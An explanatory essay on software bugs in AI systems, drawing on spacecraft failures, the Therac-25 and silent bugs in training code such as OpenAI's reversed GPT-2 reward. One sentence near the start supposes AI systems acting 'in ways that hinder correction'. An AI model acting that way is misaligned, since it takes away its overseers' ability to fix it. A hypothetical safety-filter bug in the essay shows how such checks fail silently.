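# Software bugs in new AI systems, and the risk that a fatal one is found only after deployment

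## What the worry is, and the terms it uses

A software bug is a mistake in a program, or in its settings, that can make a system do something its makers didn't intend. Almost every large program has bugs. Most bugs in the code that trains, tests, contains and serves new artificial intelligence (AI) systems waste time or money until someone fixes them. The worry is that a few could do irreparable damage before anyone knew they existed.

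How much that matters depends on what the systems are used for. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) list cars, planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons platforms among the places where machine learning is coming into use. Many of these are safety-critical systems, meaning a failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. The controller of a hospital drug pump is safety-critical, unlike a spam filter.

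Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Code written for a new kind of AI system contains bugs that its authors do not know about.
2. The checks they run before putting the system to use miss some of these bugs.
3. Some failures of such a system are beyond repair.
4. So people may discover a fatal bug only through the harm it does.

Few people who have written software would contest the empirical claims that new code has unknown bugs and that checks miss some of them. How many bugs there are and how many get through remain open questions. The claim about irreparable failures is harder to assess. Bugs have done irreparable harm to individuals, as when those in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients in the 1980s. There is no known case of a bug doing such harm to a whole society, so that part of the claim is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and most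 of the dispute is about that forecast.

The word "may" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. All three premises could be true even if none of the surviving bugs were fatal, or if a milder failure always exposed the fatal one in time. Suppose a program has n independent bugs, each with a chance m of passing the checks, and each bug that passes has a chance q of doing irreparable harm before anyone notices it. The chance that at least one bug will do such harm is 1 − (1 − mq)ⁿ, which can depend heavily on q. For example, if there are 1,000 bugs and each has a one-in-ten chance of passing (both numbers are invented), the result is about 63 percent when q is one in a hundred, but about 0.1 percent when q is one in a hundred thousand.

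The disagreement is mostly about q. People will put q very low if they expect small failures to give warning, trust operators to return to an earlier version of the system (a rollback), and think a broken program is usually useless. Those who expect AI systems to act quickly, in many copies, and perhaps in ways that hinder correction will put it higher. Nobody has measured q for advanced AI, and it is not obvious how anyone could measure it in advance.

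### A little machine learning

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A program sets these numbers through training. It shows the model examples, expresses the model's error as a single number, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. This loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

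Reinforcement learning is a kind of training for tasks where there is no right answer to imitate. The model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. In OpenAI's experiment, people provided the reward by picking the best of four samples of the model's writing. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it to check how a model reached a result. Deployment means putting a system to real use, including inside the company that built it, so a model can be deployed before any customer has seen it.

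An AI system therefore consists of code and parameters. People, or AI tools working for them, wrote the code, which includes the training program, the scoring code, the tests, the code that isolates the test environment and the software that delivers answers to users. Training produced the parameters. A bug is a mistake in the code, although it may also affect the parameters.

### From a bug to a failure

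Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a filter. A second model gives each draft answer a danger score from 0 to 100, and the filter should block any answer that scores above 80. That requirement is the filter's specification, a statement of what a program is supposed to do, which someone can check the program against. An engineer then rewrites the scoring code so that scores run from 0 to 1, but forgets to update the threshold of 80. The outdated threshold is a bug, and it causes the filter to block nothing, because no score can exceed 1.

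This is a silent bug, because the program does not crash or print an error message. Before release, the company tests the filter by sending two hundred harmless answers through it and checking that every one comes out, and they all do. The test oracle is the means of deciding whether an output is correct, and this one can catch only one kind of mistake, a harmless answer that the filter wrongly stops. Once the company deploys the new version, the bug is latent, meaning that it is present in a system in use and nobody has noticed it. The daily count of blocked answers drops to zero, which a manager might mistake for good news.

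Five weeks later a user asks for something dangerous. The model drafts an answer, the answer scores 0.97, and the filter lets it through. This is the failure, the moment when the system visibly or measurably does the wrong thing because of the bug. It required both the mistake and an input that exposed it. Changing one number repairs the filter, but it doesn't undo anything the user has already done with the answer.

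*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes two kinds of checking that might have helped. The first is verification ("Did I build the system right?"), which compares a system with its specification and would have found the stale 80. The second is validation ("Did I build the right system?"), which checks whether the specification itself is right. Here, that would mean checking whether 80 is low enough and whether the score tracks danger at all.

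Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verified result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. They argue that no proof can rule out the second problem, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove ψ against. They add that engineers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code.

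### Bugs, wrong objectives and learned behaviour

An AI system can do harm because its code contains a mistake, because its makers chose a bad objective that the code correctly implements, or because the model learned a harmful behaviour in training even though the code and objective were reasonable. The distinction matters because debugging the code addresses only the first of these causes.

A bug in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment is an unusually clear example. The team was training the model to continue a text in a positive tone. In simplified form, training pushed up r − β·KL, where r is a score for the text, learned from people's choices. KL measures how far the model's writing has drifted from the original model's, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The drift penalty keeps the text readable. Then a code cleanup reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that people disliked.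 OpenAI notes that such a reversal would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the drift penalty becomes a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals seem to have cancelled out for the penalty. Training therefore pushed up −r − β·KL, which favoured fluent text that raters would hate. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

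The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* uses OpenAI's account to reconsider an earlier view that outcomes worse than extinction are extremely improbable. The account is a fair reason to look again, because the bug left the system competent but directed it toward the opposite goal. Still, the failure required two reversals to coincide, anyone who looked at the output would have seen the problem, and as far as OpenAI reports, the damage was one spoiled training run. Since nothing irreparable happened, the case cannot show that q is above zero. It only weakens one reason for putting q very low, the belief that a broken AI system is usually useless and therefore harmless.

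Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong objective with an example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is ordered to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Its program has no mistakes, but the order should have been about how clean the floor is. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for speed and learns to spin in circles, and they call this kind of result "technically correct". The slides treat the whole problem of AI alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want, as a problem of requirements, the part of software engineering that comes before the code.

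Learned behaviour from sound code also turned up in the GPT-2 project. One version of the model learned to summarise by imitating summaries that people had written, which the team judged to be accurate. That is a sensible objective, and OpenAI reports no bug in the training. Yet when the team checked thirty of this model's summaries of Reddit posts, only eight were accurate, and for news articles the figure was nineteen of thirty. There was no faulty line to correct. (A silent bug in the training code could have produced the same scores, of course, and from the scores alone nobody could tell.)

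One case is hard to classify. When the team instead trained the summariser on 60,000 human comparisons, the model mostly copied. Only 2.5 percent of the sentences in its summaries of news articles did not already appear in the source. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a rater in a hurry can approve a copied sentence quickly. This omission looks like a bug if written instructions to raters are part of a system's configuration, but if they are part of the objective, then the objective was wrong. The copying could also be called learned behaviour, since the model found a shortcut that no one had asked for. The omission does not explain everything, because the raters strongly preferred copied text even to the human-written summaries, a preference OpenAI's team did not share.

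A workable test is to compare what somebody wrote with what they meant to write at the time. Nobody meant to write the reversed sign, so it was a bug. The instructions said what the people who wrote them intended, but those people hadn't thought of copying, so the copier, like the vacuum cleaner, is a case of a wrong objective. The test depends on knowing what people intended, and there may be no clear answer for a system that hundreds of engineers have built over several years.

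### Where the argument came from

No single author seems to have put the whole argument forward; its parts come from different texts, several of them about something other than bugs. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which some accounts credit, lists ways in which AI might be riskier than ordinary software: a wrong estimate of the state of the world, a wrong utility function (the formula for what the system maximises), and learning that leads to unintended behaviour. Coding mistakes are not on the list, which is quoted in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fourth edition comes near the premise about repair, though in a discussion of wrong objectives: researchers in a laboratory can reset a system, fix it and try again, but with capable systems in the real world this is "no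 longer viable". Russell and colleagues come closest to discussing bugs themselves. They point out that, besides everything peculiar to AI, somebody must still prove that a program correctly implements the intended learning algorithm, and they expect verified low-level software to remove large classes of bugs from general AI systems. They also list control, meaning whether anyone can still fix a system after building it wrong, as a separate problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the word "accidents" to the subject, for unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and made the wrong objective function a separate category. The step about first use came from MIRI researchers, who compared smarter-than-human AI to a space probe, which can receive corrections after launch only if the code that receives them already works.

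## Why it is hard to write correct code in a new field

Much of what we know about bugs in new kinds of machines comes from spacecraft and rockets, because space agencies have published unusually detailed accounts of their failures. These accounts point to four difficulties. Engineers discover some requirements only when something goes wrong. They reuse old code whose assumptions no longer hold. Teams misunderstand how their parts fit together. They also lack a good list of past failures to help them decide what to check.

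### Requirements that nobody had written down

The programmers of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA projects to explore the outer planets, could look up much less about what their software had to do than someone writing payroll software can today. In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), studied why testers on these projects found so many dangerous errors so late.

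The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) describes Lutz's sample as 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. All had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and all were found during integration and system testing, when engineers combine the parts and test the whole system. For each error, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, then the human mistake that caused it, then the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

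She sorted the faults into four kinds:

- A behavioural fault means that the software performs a function but gets it wrong. This kind made up 52 percent of the Voyager errors and 47 percent of Galileo's.
- An operating fault is a missing step, often a missing check that incoming data are reasonable.
- A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, like the outdated threshold of 80 in the chatbot filter. These had a 73 percent chance of being safety-related.
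- An interface fault is a wrong interaction with another part of the system.

For every kind of fault except interface faults, the main human cause was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Errors that did not threaten safety more often originated in the design phase, which comes later. Checking code against its specification is therefore an unreliable way to catch the dangerous bugs, since in many of these cases the specification left out the relevant requirement.

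Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist whose work Lutz drew on, had listed some assumptions that often turn out to be false, including that the specification is correct, that engineers can predict the conditions in which the software will run, and that they can work out in advance what it should do in all of them. Leveson and Turner (1993) claim in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in requirements, not coding errors. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers who build complicated, highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment.

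In NASA's (2016) slides on software faults, the most common types were coding faults, requirements faults and data problems, which together accounted for 82 to 86 percent of the change requests in each release. Coding, interface and integration faults were about as frequent as requirements and design faults, or more frequent. Lutz's results are more one-sided, perhaps partly because her percentages cover only errors that threatened safety. Her results can also be read optimistically, because testers found all 209 errors before the software went into use.

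### Old code in a new rocket

Reusing code that already works does not remove the problem of unknown requirements, because each successful run is evidence only about the conditions in which the code ran. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket used the inertial reference software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, and on 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an error in converting a single number.

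An inertial reference system measures a rocket's movements and the direction it is pointing. It sends these measurements to the on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

Part of their software, the alignment function, calibrated the unit while the rocket stood on the pad. Its results meant nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that people thought it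 unwise to change something that worked well.

The failure then went as follows:

1. The alignment function was still running after lift-off. One of the values it calculated was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so this value grew much larger than it ever had before.
3. The program tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value did not fit, and the conversion caused an error.
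4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this sort. The standby unit shut down at 36.7 seconds. The active unit, which was running the same code on the same motion, followed about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit's output now contained a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
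6. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had known that conversions like this one could fail. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was safe for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not produce a large enough value to cause a failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not explain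 why the three variables were unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of spotting the assumption.

The same omission explains why no test caught the bug. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, which did not include the new trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real units. A ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the failure. When investigators later ran the real software with the real trajectory, the units failed in the same way. Even a mathematical proof would have relied on the engineers' assumption about how large the horizontal bias could get, which would probably have been wrong.

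The board blamed the shutdown rule as well as the conversion. Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because a healthy second unit can take over, but not if the cause is a design error that both units share. The board thought the rule came from the Ariane programme's habit of considering software correct until someone showed that it was faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

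### Misunderstandings between teams

Ariane's on-board computer treated a diagnostic pattern as flight data, so the rocket also had an interface error, which is an error at a point where one part of a system passes something to another. NASA lost a spacecraft to the same kind of error three years later.

The Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998. On the way it periodically fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing also nudged the craft off its path. Lockheed Martin, which built the orbiter, supplied JPL's navigators with a figure for each nudge. The interface specification required these figures in newton-seconds, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software produced them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' calculations included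 only about 22 percent of each nudge. Nothing crashed, because a number that is 4.45 times too small is still a perfectly good number. (Silent bugs in training code can go unnoticed for the same reason.)

File-format problems kept the navigators from using the data for the first four months, but within a week of starting to use the files, in April 1999, they saw signs that something was wrong. They had trouble finding the cause because they could directly observe only thrust along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because the orbiter's solar array was lopsided. Nobody had explained the consequences of this to them, and they had assumed that the craft was much like an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor, whose array was symmetrical. When the data conflicted, they relied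 on email instead of filing a report in the formal problem-tracking system.

The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. By about an hour before it arrived, the navigators' estimate had fallen to as little as 110 kilometres, still above the 80-kilometre minimum it could survive. Later calculations put the true figure at 57 kilometres. Engineers found the units error six days after the orbiter disappeared. The craft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

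This case supports the argument about novelty less well than Ariane 5 does. The requirement was correct, but the developers of the ground software did not follow it, and people can confuse pounds and newtons even in the oldest branches of engineering. The spacecraft, however, was unfamiliar to the people steering it. NASA's board found that the navigators had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software, and belonged to an operation that was running three missions at once. A more experienced team might have understood what the discrepancy meant.

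Interfaces seem to cause errors regularly. The Morning Paper reports that in Lutz's sample, interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, often the systems engineers, and much less from poor communication within a team. Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume reached a similar result in 1991. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), they traced two major patterns of error to misunderstood hardware or software interfaces, and two more to misconceptions about what the system or one of its modules was for. Structured analysis and design, a method for mapping a program's parts and data flows before anyone writes it, helped with the interface errors but not with the misconceptions about purpose.

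Jolly (2013) describes a review at Lockheed Martin whose participants expected to find a handful of root causes for software problems across many programmes. They found 130, could not reduce them to a few, and eventually concluded that all the problems involved interfaces. This is suggestive, but "interface" is a broad term, since almost any fault in a large system involves two parts. Jolly also admits that the group could not definitively link most of the causes.

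Adding parts to a system also creates more chances for error, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might exchange data, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts and 190 for 20. Many of these pairs will never communicate, but each pair that does needs agreed units, formats and timing. The chatbot filter, with its mismatched scales, failed for much the same reason as the orbiter.

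### No list of past failures

In an established field, engineers know many of the ways that things go wrong because they have learned from earlier failures. The makers of the Therac-25 had little of this experience with software. The machine could treat patients with a low-intensity electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much more intense beam, so giving the wrong one could be deadly. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically prevented treatment when the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied almost entirely on software for safety. Yet the first safety analysis left the software out, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

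A hardware interlock can block the effects of unknown software bugs. Once the Therac-25's designers had removed that protection, they needed to know which bugs to look for. Feitelson's lecture slides, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, trace the overdoses to race conditions in the code that read the operator's input. A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on the exact timing of events, so the same actions may cause harm only rarely.

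Only eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines existed, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they massively overdosed six people. The early cases did not lead anyone to the bugs because investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and examined nothing else. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. That December, a woman being treated there developed reddened skin in parallel stripes. The hospital continued her treatment, and Leveson and Turner recount that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until later accidents had been explained. The staff had no known failure to compare with her unusual injury, so they had little reason to suspect the software.

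Building a catalogue of such failures takes a long time, partly because companies do not want to contribute to it. Leveson and Turner write that fear of liability and lost business makes it difficult to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. No one officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents they studied, for example, so only partial information about the software's development is available, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. Aerospace failures are better documented, but the list is still short. New Space Economy describes a dataset of 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, fewer than one a year.

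Even a good catalogue of failures might go unused. The survey *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* includes Kosmos 419, a Soviet Mars probe that failed in 1971 after a mix-up over units of time, 28 years before a confusion of units ruined the Mars Climate Orbiter. It also includes PSLV-D1, an Indian rocket whose first flight failed in 1993 after a numerical overflow, three years before an overflow ruined the first flight of Ariane 5. The engineers on the later projects may not have been able to read about these cases in time, but the two precedents weaken the claim that engineers repeat mistakes because no record exists. Sometimes there is a record, and people don't know about it or don't think it applies to them.

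Designers did not fully learn the lesson about hardware either. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Does newness mean more bugs?

All this makes it plausible that code in a new field has more bugs than code in an old one, but it does not show how many more. Lutz's percentages are shares of the errors that testers found, not errors per thousand lines of code, and her sample contains no mature project for comparison. Accident reports help even less, because they leave out the new systems that worked.

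A better test would compare defect rates, the number of bugs per thousand lines, in new and mature code of similar difficulty. There is little evidence of this kind, and it would be hard to interpret because people can count only the bugs they have found. Suppose new code starts with ten bugs per thousand lines and testers find five, while old code started with six and years of use have exposed five. Both have five known bugs per thousand lines, but the new code still has five undiscovered bugs and the old code has one. The comparison can also make new code look relatively worse than it is, if testers search it harder because they trust it less.

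According to the NASA slides, the same three types of fault were the most common in every release of the software, which suggests that the mix of mistakes did not change much as the product aged. This does not show whether the total number of faults fell.

The age of the code may be the wrong thing to measure. The alignment function on Ariane 5 was mature and had never failed in this way on Ariane 4, but the trajectory was new. A ranking by past defects would probably have put the function among the most trustworthy programs on the rocket.

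The main objection to the argument from novelty is that most of an AI system is not new. A large model depends on operating systems, databases, networks, compilers and numerical libraries that many other people use and debug every day. The code specific to AI is a much smaller part, and its developers can run most of it thousands of times before release. They can usually also fix it afterwards, whereas nobody could fix Ariane 5's software after launch. Examples from spacecraft may therefore make the problem look worse than it is for AI.

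Because a new AI system reuses mature tools and libraries, it probably has far fewer bugs than an equally large program written from scratch. This advantage is smaller when old components are used in new ways. A library that has worked for years may have to handle number formats, amounts of data or numbers of machines that its developers never considered, and somebody still has to write the code that connects it to everything else. Mature tools such as compilers also don't help developers decide what the system should do, such as what a chatbot filter should block.

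## How machine-learning code can be wrong without failing

The bug in Ariane 5's guidance software destroyed the rocket within a minute of launch. A comparable mistake in the code that trains an AI model may never cause an obvious failure. The program runs to the end, the loss goes down, and the developers get a model that works but performs somewhat worse than it should or fails in a situation nobody tested.

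Such silent bugs are common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Amazon uses to check its training runs. The paper cites a count of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, the general-purpose software that developers use to build and train models. Of these bugs, 24.3 percent made the software give wrong results without crashing. The true share is probably higher, because people can fix only the bugs they notice, and crashes are easier to notice.

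### Why nothing crashes

Training code mostly does arithmetic on large tables of numbers. It stops with an error if the dimensions of two tables don't match, but not if the numbers in them are wrong. Wen and colleagues found an example of this when they loaded OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b into a training program. A conversion step swapped the rows and columns of some tables of parameters. The tables were square, so their dimensions didn't change and the program raised no error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48. It then fell, and the run passed a test of training stability.

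Training can lower the loss even when the code has a bug, because it adjusts the parameters to suit whatever the rest of the program does. If a bug garbles one part of the model, training changes the other parts to partly compensate. The model then scores lower than it would without the bug, but its output still makes sense.

A slightly low score is hard to recognise because nobody knows what a correct version would have scored. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out one employee's pay by hand. Many programs lack such an independent check, called a test oracle, and training code is an extreme case. Developers could find out how well a model ought to do only by training it correctly, which they think they are already doing. Earlier runs are a rough guide at best. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical training runs, even with the same starting point for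 their random numbers, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points, so a bug that lowered accuracy by one point could easily go unnoticed.

Even with a correct version for comparison, a bug can take hours to show up. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared a correct training program with one that looked up some words wrongly when it split a model across several processors. The two loss curves took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to move 3 percent apart. The wrong values stood out in the model's first few layers (successive stages of the calculation), but the later layers, which worked properly, absorbed the error.

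### Data loading

A training program must first load its examples, split them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and mark which tokens the model should learn to produce. The loss is a poor check on these steps because it measures only how well the model predicts the examples it actually gets.

A data loader in Colossal-AI, an open-source training framework, served the same prompts over and over (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models*). A model can get very good at a few prompts, so a bug like this could even lower the loss. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that resized images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of the intended 224 by 224. Each training step took much longer, but the loss and accuracy changed as they would in a normal run.

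Wen and colleagues found twelve problems in which the loaded text or its markings differed from what a model's makers had specified, and eleven raised no error. In one, the program left GLM-5.3-Flash's end-of-reply token out of the loss, so training did not teach the model to stop. The model could still learn from the rest of each conversation, and its loss fell as usual.

A silent bug can do serious damage without affecting the loss if the loss doesn't measure that damage. A model that never learned to end its replies may still predict all the other tokens well. If a similar mistake left out the sentences in which a chatbot declines dangerous requests, the loss would look just as normal. The chatbot example is hypothetical, and the harm documented in these studies is mostly wasted computing time and worse models.

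### Averaging the loss

Developers often want to base each parameter adjustment on more text than fits into a processor's memory. They split the batch of text into pieces, process them one at a time, and combine the results before changing any parameters. This is called gradient accumulation, after the gradient, which lists how strongly and in which direction each parameter affects the loss. Splitting the batch should not change the result, but for some years it did in popular training libraries, until their developers corrected the error in 2024.

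The error was to take an average of averages. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The total loss is 10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0 = 110 over 100 tokens, so the correct mean is 1.10. The faulty code would average the two means and get (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.50. In general, if piece i has nᵢ tokens and mean loss ℓᵢ, the correct value is Σnᵢℓᵢ / Σnᵢ, while the faulty code computed Σℓᵢ / k for k pieces. Wen and colleagues state that the correct rule for present-day systems is to divide by the number of tokens that count towards the loss, across all pieces and processors.

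In the example, each token in the short piece counts five times as much as it should, and each token in the long piece counts a little more than half as much as it should. The model therefore learns too much from short texts. But it still gets better at predicting tokens in both short and long texts, so the faulty average still falls during training.

The bug is also easy to miss. If the pieces all have the same number of tokens, as they might in a simple test, the two formulas agree exactly. If the pieces differ in length but happen to have the same mean loss, say 1.3, both formulas give a loss of 1.3. The reported loss is then correct, but the gradient still gives the tokens in the short piece too much weight, so a test that compares only the losses would not catch the bug.

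The harm to models trained before the correction is hard to estimate because it depends on how much the lengths varied in each run, and the only direct way to measure it is to train the same model again. Similar mistakes keep turning up. Two of the eleven known bugs collected for TTrace involved scaling the loss incorrectly when a program divided its work among processors.

Other bugs affect the step after the loss is computed, when the program updates the parameters. To save memory, many programs store parameters in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 leaves the stored value unchanged. In one run with steps of about that size, Wen and colleagues found that 92 percent of the sampled parameters that should have changed did not. The loss looked normal, presumably because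 the other parameters were still changing. In their conference slides, Jiang and colleagues mention a related mistake in BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose training wrongly applied weight decay (a gradual shrinking of parameters) to every parameter.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The GPT-2 bug from 2019, in which a code cleanup reversed the sign of the reward, is probably the best-known bug in this part of a training program. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted to apply reward learning to natural language, since researchers had mostly studied it in simulated environments. Training was meant to increase r − β·KL, the score learned from people's choices minus the drift penalty.

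OpenAI describes the bug in words, so the exact formulas in the table are a reconstruction. The scores are invented, but they show why two reversals had an effect that one alone would not have had.

| Text the model might write | r | β·KL | Intended: r − β·KL | Everything reversed: −r + β·KL | Penalty reversed back: −r − β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and fluent | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
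| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

Training favours the text with the highest value, which under the intended formula is the friendly text. If the bug had reversed everything, training would have favoured gibberish, but because the drift penalty was restored, it favoured explicit, fluent text.

The program would not have registered a problem. The number it was maximizing presumably rose throughout the run, as it would have without the bug. The team slept through the run and noticed the bug only afterwards, and the raters could not stop it. OpenAI suggests that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop the line, could have prevented the outcome by letting raters stop the run.

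Popular accounts simplify the story. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted by Writer, blames a typo that flipped "a single minus sign" but omits the second reversal, without which the model would probably have been useless. The case is also unusual among silent bugs because the error was obvious from the model's output. Sampled text would not reveal, for example, that a program had averaged its losses wrongly.

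### Splitting the work among processors

Large models do not fit on one processor, so developers divide the model and the data among many. The processors then have to exchange intermediate results at the right moments. Some bugs in the TTrace collection come from a missing exchange, and others from an exchange in the wrong order or between the wrong processors.

In 2022, a bug of this kind affected the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which took three and a half months on 384 processors. The program split the large layers among the processors but gave each one a full copy of certain small layers, because splitting those would have saved little memory. The copies were supposed to stay identical. According to Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues, DeepSpeed, the Microsoft framework that updated the parameters, limited the size of the updates to these layers on the first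 processor only, so the copies slowly diverged.

Loss and accuracy stayed normal. The developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different error. Otherwise they might not have found it until they had to merge the copies into a single file, for instance to deploy the finished model. To see what merging would have done, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging its copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7 percent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 percent after 4,000.

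An extra exchange can also do harm. When Wen and colleagues split the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight ways, the program repeated a sum it had already done, giving some parameters eight times their proper gradient.

Yu and colleagues classified 308 bugs from three of the frameworks that do this work: 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and 9 from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and failures to build the software. Nearly every type of cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so the symptom was a poor guide to the cause. Of the fixes, 48 percent changed ten lines of code or fewer.

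Crashes are the most common symptom in this study partly because of how the researchers chose their sample. They included a bug only if someone had reported it, the developers had labelled it as a bug, and a fix had gone into the code. Many silent bugs are probably never reported. The nine bugs from Megatron-LM are too few to support conclusions about that framework, including that it has fewer bugs than the others.

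### Compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions that run faster on a particular machine. Developers trust the translation to do the same thing as the original. If it does not, even a careful reading of their own code will not reveal the error.

PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks, has a compiler, torch.compile, that saves its translations and reuses them until certain conditions change. In one bug that Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues describe, the compiler failed to check one of these conditions. If a developer ran the model once without computing the gradient, the model stopped updating. Unless the program had recorded the loss at every step, the developer could not tell when learning had stopped.

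*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examines bugs that make compiled models give wrong results without warning. The researchers began with 2,542 closed reports that mentioned the compiler and kept 116, after discarding those that were not bugs, had other symptoms, duplicated earlier reports, or lacked a confirmed cause. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training successfully. Of the 296 PyTorch reports that developers marked high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 concerned silent errors in the compiler, almost as many as concerned compiler crashes.

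Li and colleagues then tried five existing tools that generate test programs for compilers. Together, the tools caught 33.8 percent of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. They caught none of the bugs that arose while the compiler was working out what the developer's program did, because those bugs often needed operations that do no arithmetic, which the tools did not generate. The researchers built AlignGuard, a tool that uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble the situations behind past bugs. It found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. This shows that bugs remained in a heavily used compiler, but it does not show how many AlignGuard missed.

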